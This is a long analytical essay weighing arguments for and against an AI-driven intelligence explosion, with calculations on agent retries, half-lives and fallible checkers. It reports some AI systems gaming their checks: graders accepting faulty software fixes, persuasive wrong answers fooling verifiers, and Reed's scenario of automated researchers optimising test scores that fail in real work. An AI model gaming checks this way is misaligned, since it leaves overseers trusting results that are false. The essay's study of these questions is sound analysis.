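AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, software scores the results, and the system keeps the good versions to build on in the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain matrices with fewer multiplications than any previously known method. It also sped up some of the low-level programs used to train Google's Gemini models by an average of 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

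Benson-Tilsen was not impressed by AlphaEvolve. He expected large gains wherever there was "algebraicness to chew through", meaning roughly that one can make progress by working through combinations of well-defined pieces. He thought such gains were little evidence of general intelligence, whereas originating mathematical concepts would be a fairly strong sign of it. Demski didn't find AlphaEvolve surprising either. He wrote that language models can concentrate a search on the more promising candidates, but that it is "not clear how far that can take us". He and Benson-Tilsen disagreed about how far, and he thought AlphaEvolve provided no clear evidence for either side.

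Benson-Tilsen later said that AI solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős had changed his mind very little. He argued that "mathematical research" is too broad a category, just as "programming" covers both adjusting a button and inventing an algorithm, and that the easiest examples of a category are little guide to the hardest. He would be alarmed if mathematicians began taking lots of concepts straight from models' reasoning and building theories on them, though he added that even this might need less general intelligence than it seems to. He had good reason to distinguish proofs from concepts, and he did so before the famous proofs arrived. His qualification is less satisfactory, because it weakens the one test he had offered.

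People disagree about whether AI has started to pass that test. One participant in the discussion with Ruthenis said that when a great mathematician does new work, everybody else has to spend weeks learning to think in new ways before they can follow it. He thought mathematicians with the right background can follow an AI proof almost at once. Another participant had seen mathematicians find small conceptual insights in AI solutions to Erdős problems. Both could be right if the insights so far have been small enough for a specialist to absorb quickly.

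A more damaging reply is that small insights, each a lesser advance than the transformer (the design behind today's language models), might together produce AI that is better than people at everything. Another commenter doubted that there is a firm boundary between the two kinds of discovery. If a new concept is made up of many small steps, an agent can take those steps quickly, but they do not become part of how a model thinks until the next round of training. Conceptual progress would then be slow but not impossible. Benson-Tilsen's argument holds only if some concepts cannot be reached through small steps, and we cannot tell from AlphaEvolve or the 2026 proofs whether such concepts exist.

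### Evolution and blind search

Evolution shows that search can produce general intelligence, because it made the human brain without any understanding. A commenter raised this point with Steven Byrnes, who researches how brain-like AI might work, and asked why reinforcement learning on language models couldn't rediscover the core of intelligence by similar brute force.

Byrnes replied that there are two ways to design a large-scale learning algorithm: research, in which somebody runs small experiments, puzzles over the results and tries again, and blind search. Every such algorithm in AI so far, from the perceptron of the 1950s to the transformer, came from research, and blind search has at most picked a few of the settings. He expects that to continue.

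This is a strong argument against brute force in the strict sense. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve animal brains, and a company copying this process would have to train something with each candidate algorithm to test it. But today's agents don't search blindly. Byrnes himself answered "maybe kinda" to the idea that language models might do the research in place of people. Patel is betting on that possibility, and the history of human research can't rule it out.

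The commenter added that one algorithm might discover a better one only once, because the better one would then take over the work. If so, we should expect no precedent whether the discovery is still to come or never happens, so the lack of one doesn't support either side.

Ruthenis also distrusted the comparison because, he argued, technology has no path of small changes leading from one design to a very different one. Evolution can turn one organism into a very different one through small genetic changes, as long as every animal along the way can survive, but nobody invented the aeroplane by gradually improving carriages. Critics replied that small, separate improvements can still add up. In a public contest to train a small language model quickly, 21 innovations had cut the training time by a factor of 15. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, pointed out that the transformer also grew out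 of several earlier inventions, and that the long-run record of how well models predict text shows no obvious jump when it arrived. Ruthenis partly retracted this argument, but he still expects general intelligence to come from some line of research that is now out of favour, much as cars replaced horses without descending from them.

Even then, the wait could be short. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that if something has lasted T years, it will probably last about T more. In its usual form, the law gives a t/(T + t) chance that the wait ends within the next t years. The transformer is nine years old, so there is an even chance of an equally important idea within nine years and a 25% chance within three, since 3/(9 + 3) = 1/4. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which dates from about 2010, the chance reaches 25% after roughly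 five years. Each calculation rests on a single interval, and the next big idea may not be the one that general intelligence requires. But the argument is a good reply to people who think language models won't get there and conclude from this alone that general intelligence is decades away. Ruthenis doesn't draw that conclusion, and his rough guess in 2025 was 5 to 15 years.

Byrnes has a more specific doubt about whether models can keep learning after training. A model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay fixed while people use it. Anything an agent discovers during a task is therefore kept in its *context window*, the text it can take into account at once, or in notes outside the model. Byrnes thinks models cope badly with complex, interconnected new concepts that exist only there. If he is right, a sealed data centre full of these models could not build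 new sciences, even with the equivalent of a century to work.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* sets out the natural reply that long context windows and good note-keeping might do the job of human memory, much as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. But windows have limits, and finding the right note gets harder as notes pile up. Companies can also train the next model on what the last one's agents discovered. Byrnes doubts that such a closed loop would produce useful new concepts. When somebody cited a promising system, he answered that it relied on Lean, a proof checker, to judge its proofs, while people did mathematics long before such tools existed.

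Experts have disagreed about how hard this problem is. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in 2025, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Greenblatt's account of agents that quickly understand a large codebase and then stop improving suggests that Douglas was too optimistic.

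### Reed's sealed data centre

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) is willing to suppose that AI will fully automate AI research, but he denies that superintelligence in other fields would quickly follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. Reed imagines automated researchers confined to a data centre, improving their successors against tests until the scores look superhuman. The successors then fail at real work outside.

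Reed's argument starts from the premise that nobody gets good at most things without practice. Models have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lost at noughts and crosses, which suggests to Reed that they learn the skills they practise rather than drawing on one general ability. Mechanize says that one engineer spends a week on each of its training environments, repairing a single failure seen in a leading model. Patel had made the related point in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if models will soon learn on the job, companies are wasting effort by teaching them in advance to use web browsers and Excel. These are good reasons to think that the models of the time generalised poorly, but they are weaker evidence about models that automated researchers might build, since companies train for the skills they can sell now.

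Reed's second premise is that the data for most kinds of practice don't exist. Text is full of descriptions and advice, but it seldom records the steps someone took to do a job. Programming is the main exception, because the code is the work. For most other tasks, he writes, training a language model is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. For example, he noticed that Claude writes compelling advice about the card game Dominion but doesn't play it very well. He admits that his claim about what data the companies hold is partly a guess.

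Many people would answer that better algorithms will learn more from each example, but Reed replies that even a thousandfold improvement achieves nothing if there are no relevant examples. That is true, but most jobs provide some. A new diplomat has no record of her own negotiations to study either. She arrives with a general knowledge of people and learns the rest from her first few attempts. A model that learned as well as she does would still need real cases from outside the data centre, but it might need dozens where today's methods need millions.

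Reed doubts that a sealed data centre could produce such a learner, because its researchers would have no varied set of real problems on which to compare learning algorithms. Greenblatt's plan to train AI on thousands of unfamiliar environments is an attempt to supply that variety artificially. Nobody yet knows whether artificial environments are varied enough.

That leaves simulation, which Reed rejects for two reasons. First, the researchers couldn't tell whether a simulated skill was real. He cites a finding that human maintainers would have turned down almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. If grading is that unreliable in programming, he asks, how would one Claude model know whether it had made the next one better at winning a presidential election?

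His second reason, which comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that some information comes into existence only when people act. A company learns what customers want by offering them something, and no computer can look up the answer beforehand, however intelligent it is. Reed compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He plans his strategy for weeks, but the other players usually make it unworkable within five minutes.

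The argument from Hayek works well for markets, elections and wars, where success depends on what other people decide to do, but it is much weaker in engineering. Whether a chip overheats doesn't depend on anybody's preferences, and Figure's robot learned to walk in simulation. The argument is therefore a weak objection to the AI Greenblatt describes, which excels at engineering but not at politics.

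AI companies also sell their models to the public rather than keeping them in sealed data centres, and Reed expects the companies to gather practice data by moving into one industry after another. He thinks superintelligence is possible and that the world will almost certainly not look normal in fifty years. His argument mainly counts against a sudden, hidden explosion inside one company. How quickly the slower, industry-by-industry route works depends partly on whether businesses agree to share records of their staff's daily work. Reed thinks businesses should realise how valuable those records are and bargain accordingly.

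## The case that capable agents need not cause an intelligence explosion

Reed's automated researchers disappoint because what they build is of little use outside the data centre. Other sceptics can grant that agents will do excellent research and that the results will work everywhere, but still doubt that this would cause an intelligence explosion.

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI developers tell the public how much of their research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents and where the computing power goes. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development.

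Later that month, Arvind Narayanan, who leads a group at Princeton University that tests AI agents, wrote a short note responding to readers who took Anthropic's chart as a sign that an intelligence explosion was close. He thought they were conflating six different things, each of which can happen without the next: delegating tasks to AI, automating tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion.

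### Narayanan's chain

People delegate a task when they give it to an agent and check the result. They have automated it only when they can stop checking, which requires the agent to be reliable as well as skilled. Narayanan's July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), described his group's tests of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy may succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or it may fail unpredictably on 30% of its attempts at any task. A company could leave the first agent unsupervised on the tasks it can do, but somebody would have to check everything the second one did.

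An agent's unreliability matters less when there is a good way to check its work, as there is when it tries to make a training run faster. This gap will therefore probably close sooner in AI research than in law or medicine.

The next step in the argument is from tasks to whole processes, and Narayanan bases it on what happened to software engineering. A year earlier, many people expected that once AI could write nearly all the code, output would explode, customers would build their own programs instead of buying them, and engineers would become obsolete. AI now writes more or less all the code at many companies, but they still need engineers, they release software moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are better off. Narayanan calls this precedent "no guarantee" but thinks we should by default expect AI research to follow it.

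His explanation is that writing code was only about a third of the job. Engineers also have to decide what to build, test it, fit it into customers' systems and answer for it when it breaks. If AI did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, the whole job would go only one and a half times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the constraint at Anthropic too as Claude wrote more.

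The software engineering precedent is a good guide to partial automation, but a much weaker one to what happens if agents take over the review as well, because what limits progress changes each time AI takes over another part of the job. Much of the rest of a software engineer's job also involves customers, and a company running experiments on its own models has fewer customers to satisfy.

Narayanan still expects some human work to remain. Level 5, the highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart, stood at 0%, and he thinks that level probably means full autonomy on single tasks rather than AI building its own successor. He predicts that AI will take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, and that people will do the work in between, which is "hard to formalize but still essential". An example might be noticing that two teams' results contradict each other and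 deciding which to trust. His prediction is plausible, but predictions about what AI won't learn to do have a poor record.

#### From automation to faster progress

Even fully automated research might not speed up progress. Narayanan points to what he calls the *production-progress paradox*, in which individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. He suspects that AI makes this worse, because researchers who all consult similar models may end up with similar ideas. Institutions also reward productivity over progress, because productivity is easy to see at the time and progress becomes clear only in retrospect. He adds that it is probably too early to tell whether this will hurt companies that rely on AI for research.

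AI research is better placed than most sciences to avoid the problem, because a company doesn't need to wait twenty years to find out whether a new method halves the cost of training a model. Narayanan also wrote before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that progress roughly doubled. This is the best evidence against him on this link, but it is hard for outsiders to weigh because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation. Smith notes that the study also used Anthropic's internal measure of capability rather than the better-known public one.

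People who expect rapid progress also accept that AI raises researchers' productivity more than it raises overall progress, though they disagree widely about how much more. Anthropic once estimated that, for overall progress to double, AI would have to raise its staff's productivity by roughly ten times as much as it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a roughly 40-fold speed-up in the staff's work, and argues that about 5-fold would be enough. A speed-up in researchers' work is therefore weak evidence of how much faster the models improve.

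#### From faster progress to an explosion

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term recursive self-improvement for AI that develops its own successor without human help, and says that this hasn't happened yet and isn't inevitable. In his talk, Narayanan complained that people use the term for very different achievements. At one extreme, a model suggests many small changes to its own design and software keeps the ones that work, which he calls "glorified hyperparameter search" (an automated search for good settings). At the other, AI replaces the hundreds of thousands of people around the world whose ideas improve AI. A company that had achieved only the first could truthfully announce recursive self-improvement and leave everybody thinking it had achieved the second.

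Narayanan thinks the human bottleneck is a good thing because it keeps people in control. He would rather governments regulate the closed loop than limit computing power, and he welcomed OpenAI's statement that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. This part of his case is better as advice than as a forecast, because if people stay in the loop by companies' choice, the loop could close when one company changes its mind.

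He doubts the last link because "the bottlenecks are external". An AI trying to cure cancer will still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. No AI will predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because the atmosphere is chaotic, and he thinks a surprising number of tasks have similar limits.

These are good reasons to expect medicine to change more slowly than software. But they are weak grounds for doubting that a loop inside an AI company would run away, since training a better model doesn't require patients or weather forecasts. That doubt needs support from reasons that apply to AI research.

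### Lambert's lossy loop

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, writes in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), on his blog Interconnects, that a runaway loop of AI self-improvement rests on three assumptions: models can keep producing better models, each round brings a bigger improvement than the last, and the loop loses no efficiency as it runs. He agrees that AI is becoming central to its own development. But he expects friction to undermine all three assumptions, so that progress will look in hindsight more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

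Much of the friction arises because only narrow kinds of research can be automated. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, but a model with lower error isn't necessarily more useful to users. The best researchers make many ideas work together while watching many measures at once. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in the final stages of training is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse elsewhere. He recalls that "AutoML", which was meant to find better model designs automatically, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

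*State of play of AI progress*, his earlier essay from April 2025, gives an example from the training of a model called Tülu 3. He and his colleagues found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved the model's mathematics. He calls this a lucky find, not something anyone could have reached through step-by-step improvement. But an agent that ran thousands of small experiments and routinely measured everything might find the same effect, though it would still have to recognise which of its many odd results were worth following up.

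Directing many agents is another source of friction. Lambert thinks a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anybody could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He expects AI managers to have the same problem soon. The last source of friction is political. The largest experiments use billions of dollars' worth of computing power, and leaders have to decide who gets it. Lambert doesn't think this slows research very much, but he doubts any company would hand over that much computing power to AI alone.

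The underlying idea is the *complexity brake*, which Lambert takes from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. According to the Wikipedia summary that Lambert quotes, Allen's idea is that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. The summary cites a finding that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak evidence, because patents vary enormously in importance and the number per person can fall while the total rises. AI has also improved a great deal without anyone understanding intelligence very well, as Sutton's Bitter Lesson would lead us to expect.

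Lambert's own version of the argument, which is about the systems rather than the science, is more convincing. He argues that as a system gains components, a change to any one of them matters less. The original GPT-4 was a single set of weights, while ChatGPT now also depends on search, memory and the ability to run code.

A reader who thinks a rapid explosion is likely replied to the 2025 essay that superhuman programming isn't enough to cause one in *AI 2027*, the scenario Lambert was criticising. AI programmers in the scenario speed up research about 5 times, though the reader's own guess is 3. The speed-up reaches about 25 times only when AI beats people at all of AI research, including the messy work with data and the search for new approaches. A company could then use a fifth of its computing power to run 200,000 copies of the AI at 40 times human speed, equivalent to about 8 million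 workers.

The reply is fair. Lambert's examples are evidence that full automation is far off, and he may be right. But except for his point about directing large numbers of agents, they are poor evidence about what would happen after full automation.

Lambert also wrote in 2025 that AI would make "a ton of progress" without an obvious acceleration, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. By his 2026 essay, he expected a year of very fast progress but thought it would level off: "The bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential." A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply before it flattens. In his account, larger models produced one burst of progress, reasoning models produced another, and AI help with engineering is producing a third.

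A doubling in the pace of progress fits that story as well as it fits the start of an explosion. His 2025 essay suggests a test. If extra research paid for itself many times over, companies would move computing power from serving customers to research. The figures on computing power that Anthropic wants companies to publish would help outsiders see whether that is happening, although a company might also serve more customers to pay for its next round of research.

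### Thorstad on sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants even more than Lambert does. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level. He disputes the claim that self-improving AI would then grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond us.

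He first shows how much growth this involves. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that a period of rapid growth isn't enough, because rapid growth often stops. A famous 1960 model of world population, fitted to a period of accelerating growth, predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. By 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion.

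Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find over time, just as fish become harder to catch once the easy ones are gone. Drug companies got more than 40 approved drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. AI researchers might be better at finding ideas, but the easiest ones would already have been found. He adds that a single bottleneck can limit overall progress even when everything else speeds up, as Amdahl's law implies. Physics and cost also limit hardware. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and the factories that make them cost billions.

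His last argument is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and several other fields. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

The evidence from games is weaker than it looks. In the Elo ratings used for chess and Go, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. A commenter on the LessWrong post *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* made a related objection about tests of AI. Scores on a fixed test must flatten as they approach the maximum, and designers choose questions that models won't master too quickly,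 so he thought the curves would look much the same however fast AI was improving.

The argument about ideas is much better but not decisive, and Thorstad himself notes that some models of an explosion already include diminishing returns. Unlike fishing, where the catch doesn't help anyone fish, AI research yields better or cheaper researchers. Discoveries could therefore speed up even as each becomes harder, provided that the research force grows faster than the difficulty. Philosophy alone can't establish which grows faster. Naam tries to measure this by estimating the strength of the loop.

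Thorstad is most persuasive when he criticizes the arguments philosophers had offered for sustained growth. David Chalmers held that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person, only somewhat less able, would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than him without being able to design a computer.

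Thorstad writes that the research effort needed to keep chips improving at their usual rate rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Bostrom had assumed that this effort stayed roughly constant while computing capacity doubled every 18 months.

These arguments leave the burden of proof on people who expect an explosion of that size, as Thorstad intended. But most 2026 forecasts are for smaller gains. Greenblatt expects automation to bring four or five years' worth of progress in one year, which is far less than a thousandfold increase in intelligence. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". His argument against unbounded growth may therefore be right without being a strong objection to Greenblatt's forecast.

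*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, the organisation where Davidson works, also relies on weaker assumptions. It argues that even if companies stopped adding computing power and algorithmic progress slowed, AI that could really substitute for human researchers would bring about a century of technological progress in a decade. This answers the argument from slowing growth well because it accepts the slowdown. Narayanan's argument is a stronger objection, since a century's worth of new medicines would still have to go through clinical trials.

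### Superintelligence without an explosion

AI could pass the best humans simply by continuing to improve, without an intelligence explosion. Smith doubts that the explosion is the right thing to argue about, but he writes that almost every AI safety discussion he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it. These discussions draw on a picture he knows from Vernor Vinge's science fiction, in which AI passes some threshold and becomes godlike almost at once.

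Steady improvement can also be very fast. Thorstad calculates that a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow to count as an explosion. Williams cites evidence that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete half the time has doubled every three to four months since 2024. At four months per doubling, a thousandfold increase takes a little over three years, even if the doubling time never shortens. Completing longer software tasks is not the same as being more intelligent, and the trend may depend on spending that can't keep growing. Still, refuting the explosion does not show that superintelligence is decades away. Lambert similarly accepts that the lossy progress he describes could still produce AI able to replace most remote workers.

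Williams separates the views of people who expect superintelligence soon into three claims: AI will soon automate most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. Each claim is about both what will happen and how fast. He sympathises with sceptics about the speed, partly because extraordinary things rarely happen and we should start from that expectation. But he knows of no decisive argument for their view, so he thinks sceptics must accept that the three claims might be true, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a practical reason to agree: it may be hard either to detect an intelligence explosion or to rule one out in advance.

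Narayanan argues that learning and tools, rather than biology, limit human performance on most tasks, and that we would already look superintelligent to a visitor from the ancient world. Better AI therefore makes people more capable too, and he thinks people working with AI can stay ahead of AI working alone. That is true only while the person adds something the AI couldn't do by itself.

Even if AI eventually became just as capable, a gradual rise would give rival companies and governments more chance to keep up with the leader, and everyone else longer to notice problems and respond. Thorstad concludes that people who predict catastrophe without an intelligence explosion have to work harder to explain how AI would gain control and why the danger calls for action today.

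## How far repeated attempts can go, and what they cost

Both sides of the argument appeal to persistence, but they seldom work out how much an agent gains by trying again. Suppose an agent has the same chance p of solving a problem at every attempt, no attempt affects another, and a perfect checker recognises a right answer. One attempt fails with chance 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with chance (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

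*1 − (1 − p)^k*

If an agent's chance of success on each attempt, p, is 1 in 1,000, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. On average it needs 1/p attempts, so the expected cost of a right answer is the cost of one attempt divided by p. METR (2026) includes this measure in a review of ways to score agents. At $1 an attempt, a right answer from this agent would cost $1,000 on average, half the price of an expert who charged $2,000 and never failed.

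Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If p drops tenfold, an agent needs only ten times as many attempts on average to succeed, which is why persistence can look so powerful. But p can fall far more than tenfold as a task gets longer.

### The half-life of an agent

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for how fast it falls. His data came from METR, which had run agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, and had timed people on the same tasks. Ord suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, where the minutes are those a person would need. For a task of length t, the chance of success is then

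*p = 2^(−t/h)*

where h is the agent's half-life, which is the same thing as its 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes a one-hour task half the time, a two-hour task a quarter of the time and a ten-hour task about once in 1,000 attempts. If it has an even chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord thought the likely reason was that long tasks consist of many smaller ones, and failing any of them makes the whole attempt fail. This would also mean agents were bad at recovering from their own mistakes.

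The rule predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes four times out of five, is about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the two horizons were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered that close enough to a third, given how noisy the data were. But METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the models' 80% horizons at a sixth to a quarter of their 50% horizons, which is lower than the rule predicts.

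Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with the Weibull distribution, a more flexible curve that engineers use to describe how machine parts wear out. The formula becomes p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ). When κ is 1, this is Ord's rule. When κ is below 1, the risk of failure per minute appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model. It was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. For the best models, this implies 80% horizons roughly 3.5 to 6.6 times shorter than the 50% ones, which fits METR's figures better. Ord accepted that Hamilton was probably right in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

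The correction makes an enormous difference to the number of retries a long task seems to need:

| Task length, in half-lives | Attempts per success if κ = 1 | Attempts per success if κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 66 |

The last column is too optimistic because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as Ord noted in a footnote to his original paper. If an agent fails at a constant rate during each task, but the rate is higher for some tasks than for others, the easy tasks will supply most of the successes at long lengths, and the risk of failure will appear to fall in the average curve. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that such a curve, however precisely measured, cannot rule out even a risk that rises during each task. Sixteen attempts per success may therefore mean that an agent solves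 some ten-hour tasks almost every time and would need thousands of attempts at others.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) ran a cleaner test on nine models by making the same kind of task longer. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best-fitting curve was one in which each extra step multiplies the chance of success by the same fraction, as in Ord's rule. In the other eight, success mostly stayed high up to some length and then collapsed. So the half-life is a reasonable first guess for a single kind of work, even though it fits METR's mixed collection less well.

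Zhao's experiments suggest it may even be too generous. He gave two small open models chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. One model got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but in only 573 when the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. These weren't agents doing realistic work, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that a long task is just a short one followed by another.

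### Saving progress

Suppose an agent faces a task with 20 stages and passes each stage half the time. If a checker examines every stage and the agent keeps whatever passes, the agent needs two attempts per stage on average, or 40 in all.

Now suppose that any failure sends the agent back to the beginning. Let E(n) be the expected number of stage attempts needed to pass n stages in a row. To pass n, the agent must first pass n − 1, which takes E(n − 1) attempts, and then try the last stage. Half the time that works, and half the time it has to start again, so it goes through this whole cycle twice on average:

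*E(n) = 2 × (E(n − 1) + 1)*

Starting from E(0) = 0, this gives 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on, or 2^(n+1) − 2. For 20 stages, that is 2,097,150 stage attempts. This assumes the agent notices each failure at once. If it learned only at the end of a run that something had gone wrong, it would need about a million complete runs, or about 21 million stage attempts.

Persistence takes few attempts when an agent can check its work in parts and prohibitively many when it can't. A Lean proof is close to the first case, because a lemma that passes the check stays proved. A business strategy is closer to the second, since nobody may know for a year whether the first decision was a mistake.

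A better model helps much more when the agent can't save its progress. If the agent passed each stage 90% of the time instead of 50%, the expected number of attempts would fall from 40 to 22 with saved progress, and from 2.1 million to 72 without it. An agent that suddenly succeeds at long, uncheckable tasks has probably become more reliable at each step, because succeeding through repetition alone would have taken too many attempts.

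Zhao's arithmetic chains also provide some evidence that saving progress helps. When he gave the model the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a fresh task, its error rate dropped back to the level of a short chain. He notes that somebody has to supply a verified result to restart from.

### Attempts that fail together

The retry formula assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts by one model usually aren't. The model has the same training and often the same instructions each time, so it tends to have the same blind spots. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks at the first attempt. A second attempt might raise the total to 75, but it will add nothing if the agent can always do those 50 and never the rest. METR's data are closer to the second case. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that when METR ran an agent repeatedly on one task, the runs all succeeded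 or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a language model up to 250 independent tries at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, and counted a problem as solved if any try passed the tests. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one try and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-try system of the time. Retrying could also save money. Five tries per problem with a cheap model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one try with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

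This result was impressive but far below what the formula gives if every problem is equally hard. With a 15.9% chance on every problem, 250 tries would have solved essentially all of them. The 44% that remained must mostly have had chances well under 1 in 100, and some may have had no real chance at all. The easier problems get solved first, so each doubling of the number of tries tends to solve fewer new ones. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, had already shown this pattern. According to figures that METR quotes, it solved over 15% of problems with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million.

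The Pythia family of small models solved no programming-contest problems, even with 10,000 tries per problem. Brown and colleagues suspected that the models had seen too little code in training. That many tries cannot distinguish a zero chance of success from a one-in-a-billion chance, but the difference has no practical importance to someone paying for the attempts.

Later work has studied agents with much larger budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that an apparent ceiling on what extra computation can achieve may be caused by the test itself, for instance because it doesn't let the agent use the extra budget well. But METR quotes the same paper as finding that newer models gain mainly from "greater task reach and reliability rather than improved efficiency". A new model's main advantage, then, is that it can do things its predecessor couldn't do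 at any tested budget, which supports Smith's emphasis on better models.

### Checkers that make mistakes

So far the checker has been perfect. Suppose instead that it accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones, and that the agent's chance of a right answer is still 1 in 1,000. Out of 100,000 attempts, 100 will be right and 99,900 wrong. The checker will accept all 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the answers it accepts are right. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the general formula:

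*share of accepted answers that are right = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)*

Here T is the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and F is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so more attempts produce more accepted answers but don't make each one more likely to be right. An agent that stops at the first accepted answer stops after about 91 attempts on average, long before the 1,000 it would typically need to find a right one.

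Such a checker is still a useful filter, because a person looking for a right answer would read about 11 accepted candidates instead of 1,000 raw ones. But on a harder problem, where p is one in a million, only 1 in 10,000 accepted answers would be right. The checker has to get better as the problems get harder, or people have to do more of the checking.

Running the check twice raises the share of right answers among those that pass both from 9% to 91% if the two checks make independent mistakes. But some wrong answers are persuasive and will fool the same checker repeatedly. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* describes a case in which 60% of wrong answers are of this kind and each fools the checker three times out of four. Taking a majority vote over many checks then lowers the share of accepted answers that are right from 56% to 50%, because a wrong answer that usually passes a single check always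 passes the vote.

Experiments with real checkers have had the same problem. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) checked programs with human-written tests and assigned a penalty to each faulty program that passed. More attempts soon brought diminishing and then negative returns, because the easy tasks were solved early and the remaining attempts went to hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong.

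When no automatic checker exists, the usual substitutes are to take the model's most common answer or to have a second model score the answers. Brown and colleagues tried both on mathematics problems. As the number of tries per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer among the tries rose from 83% to 98%, but the share for which these methods selected a right answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

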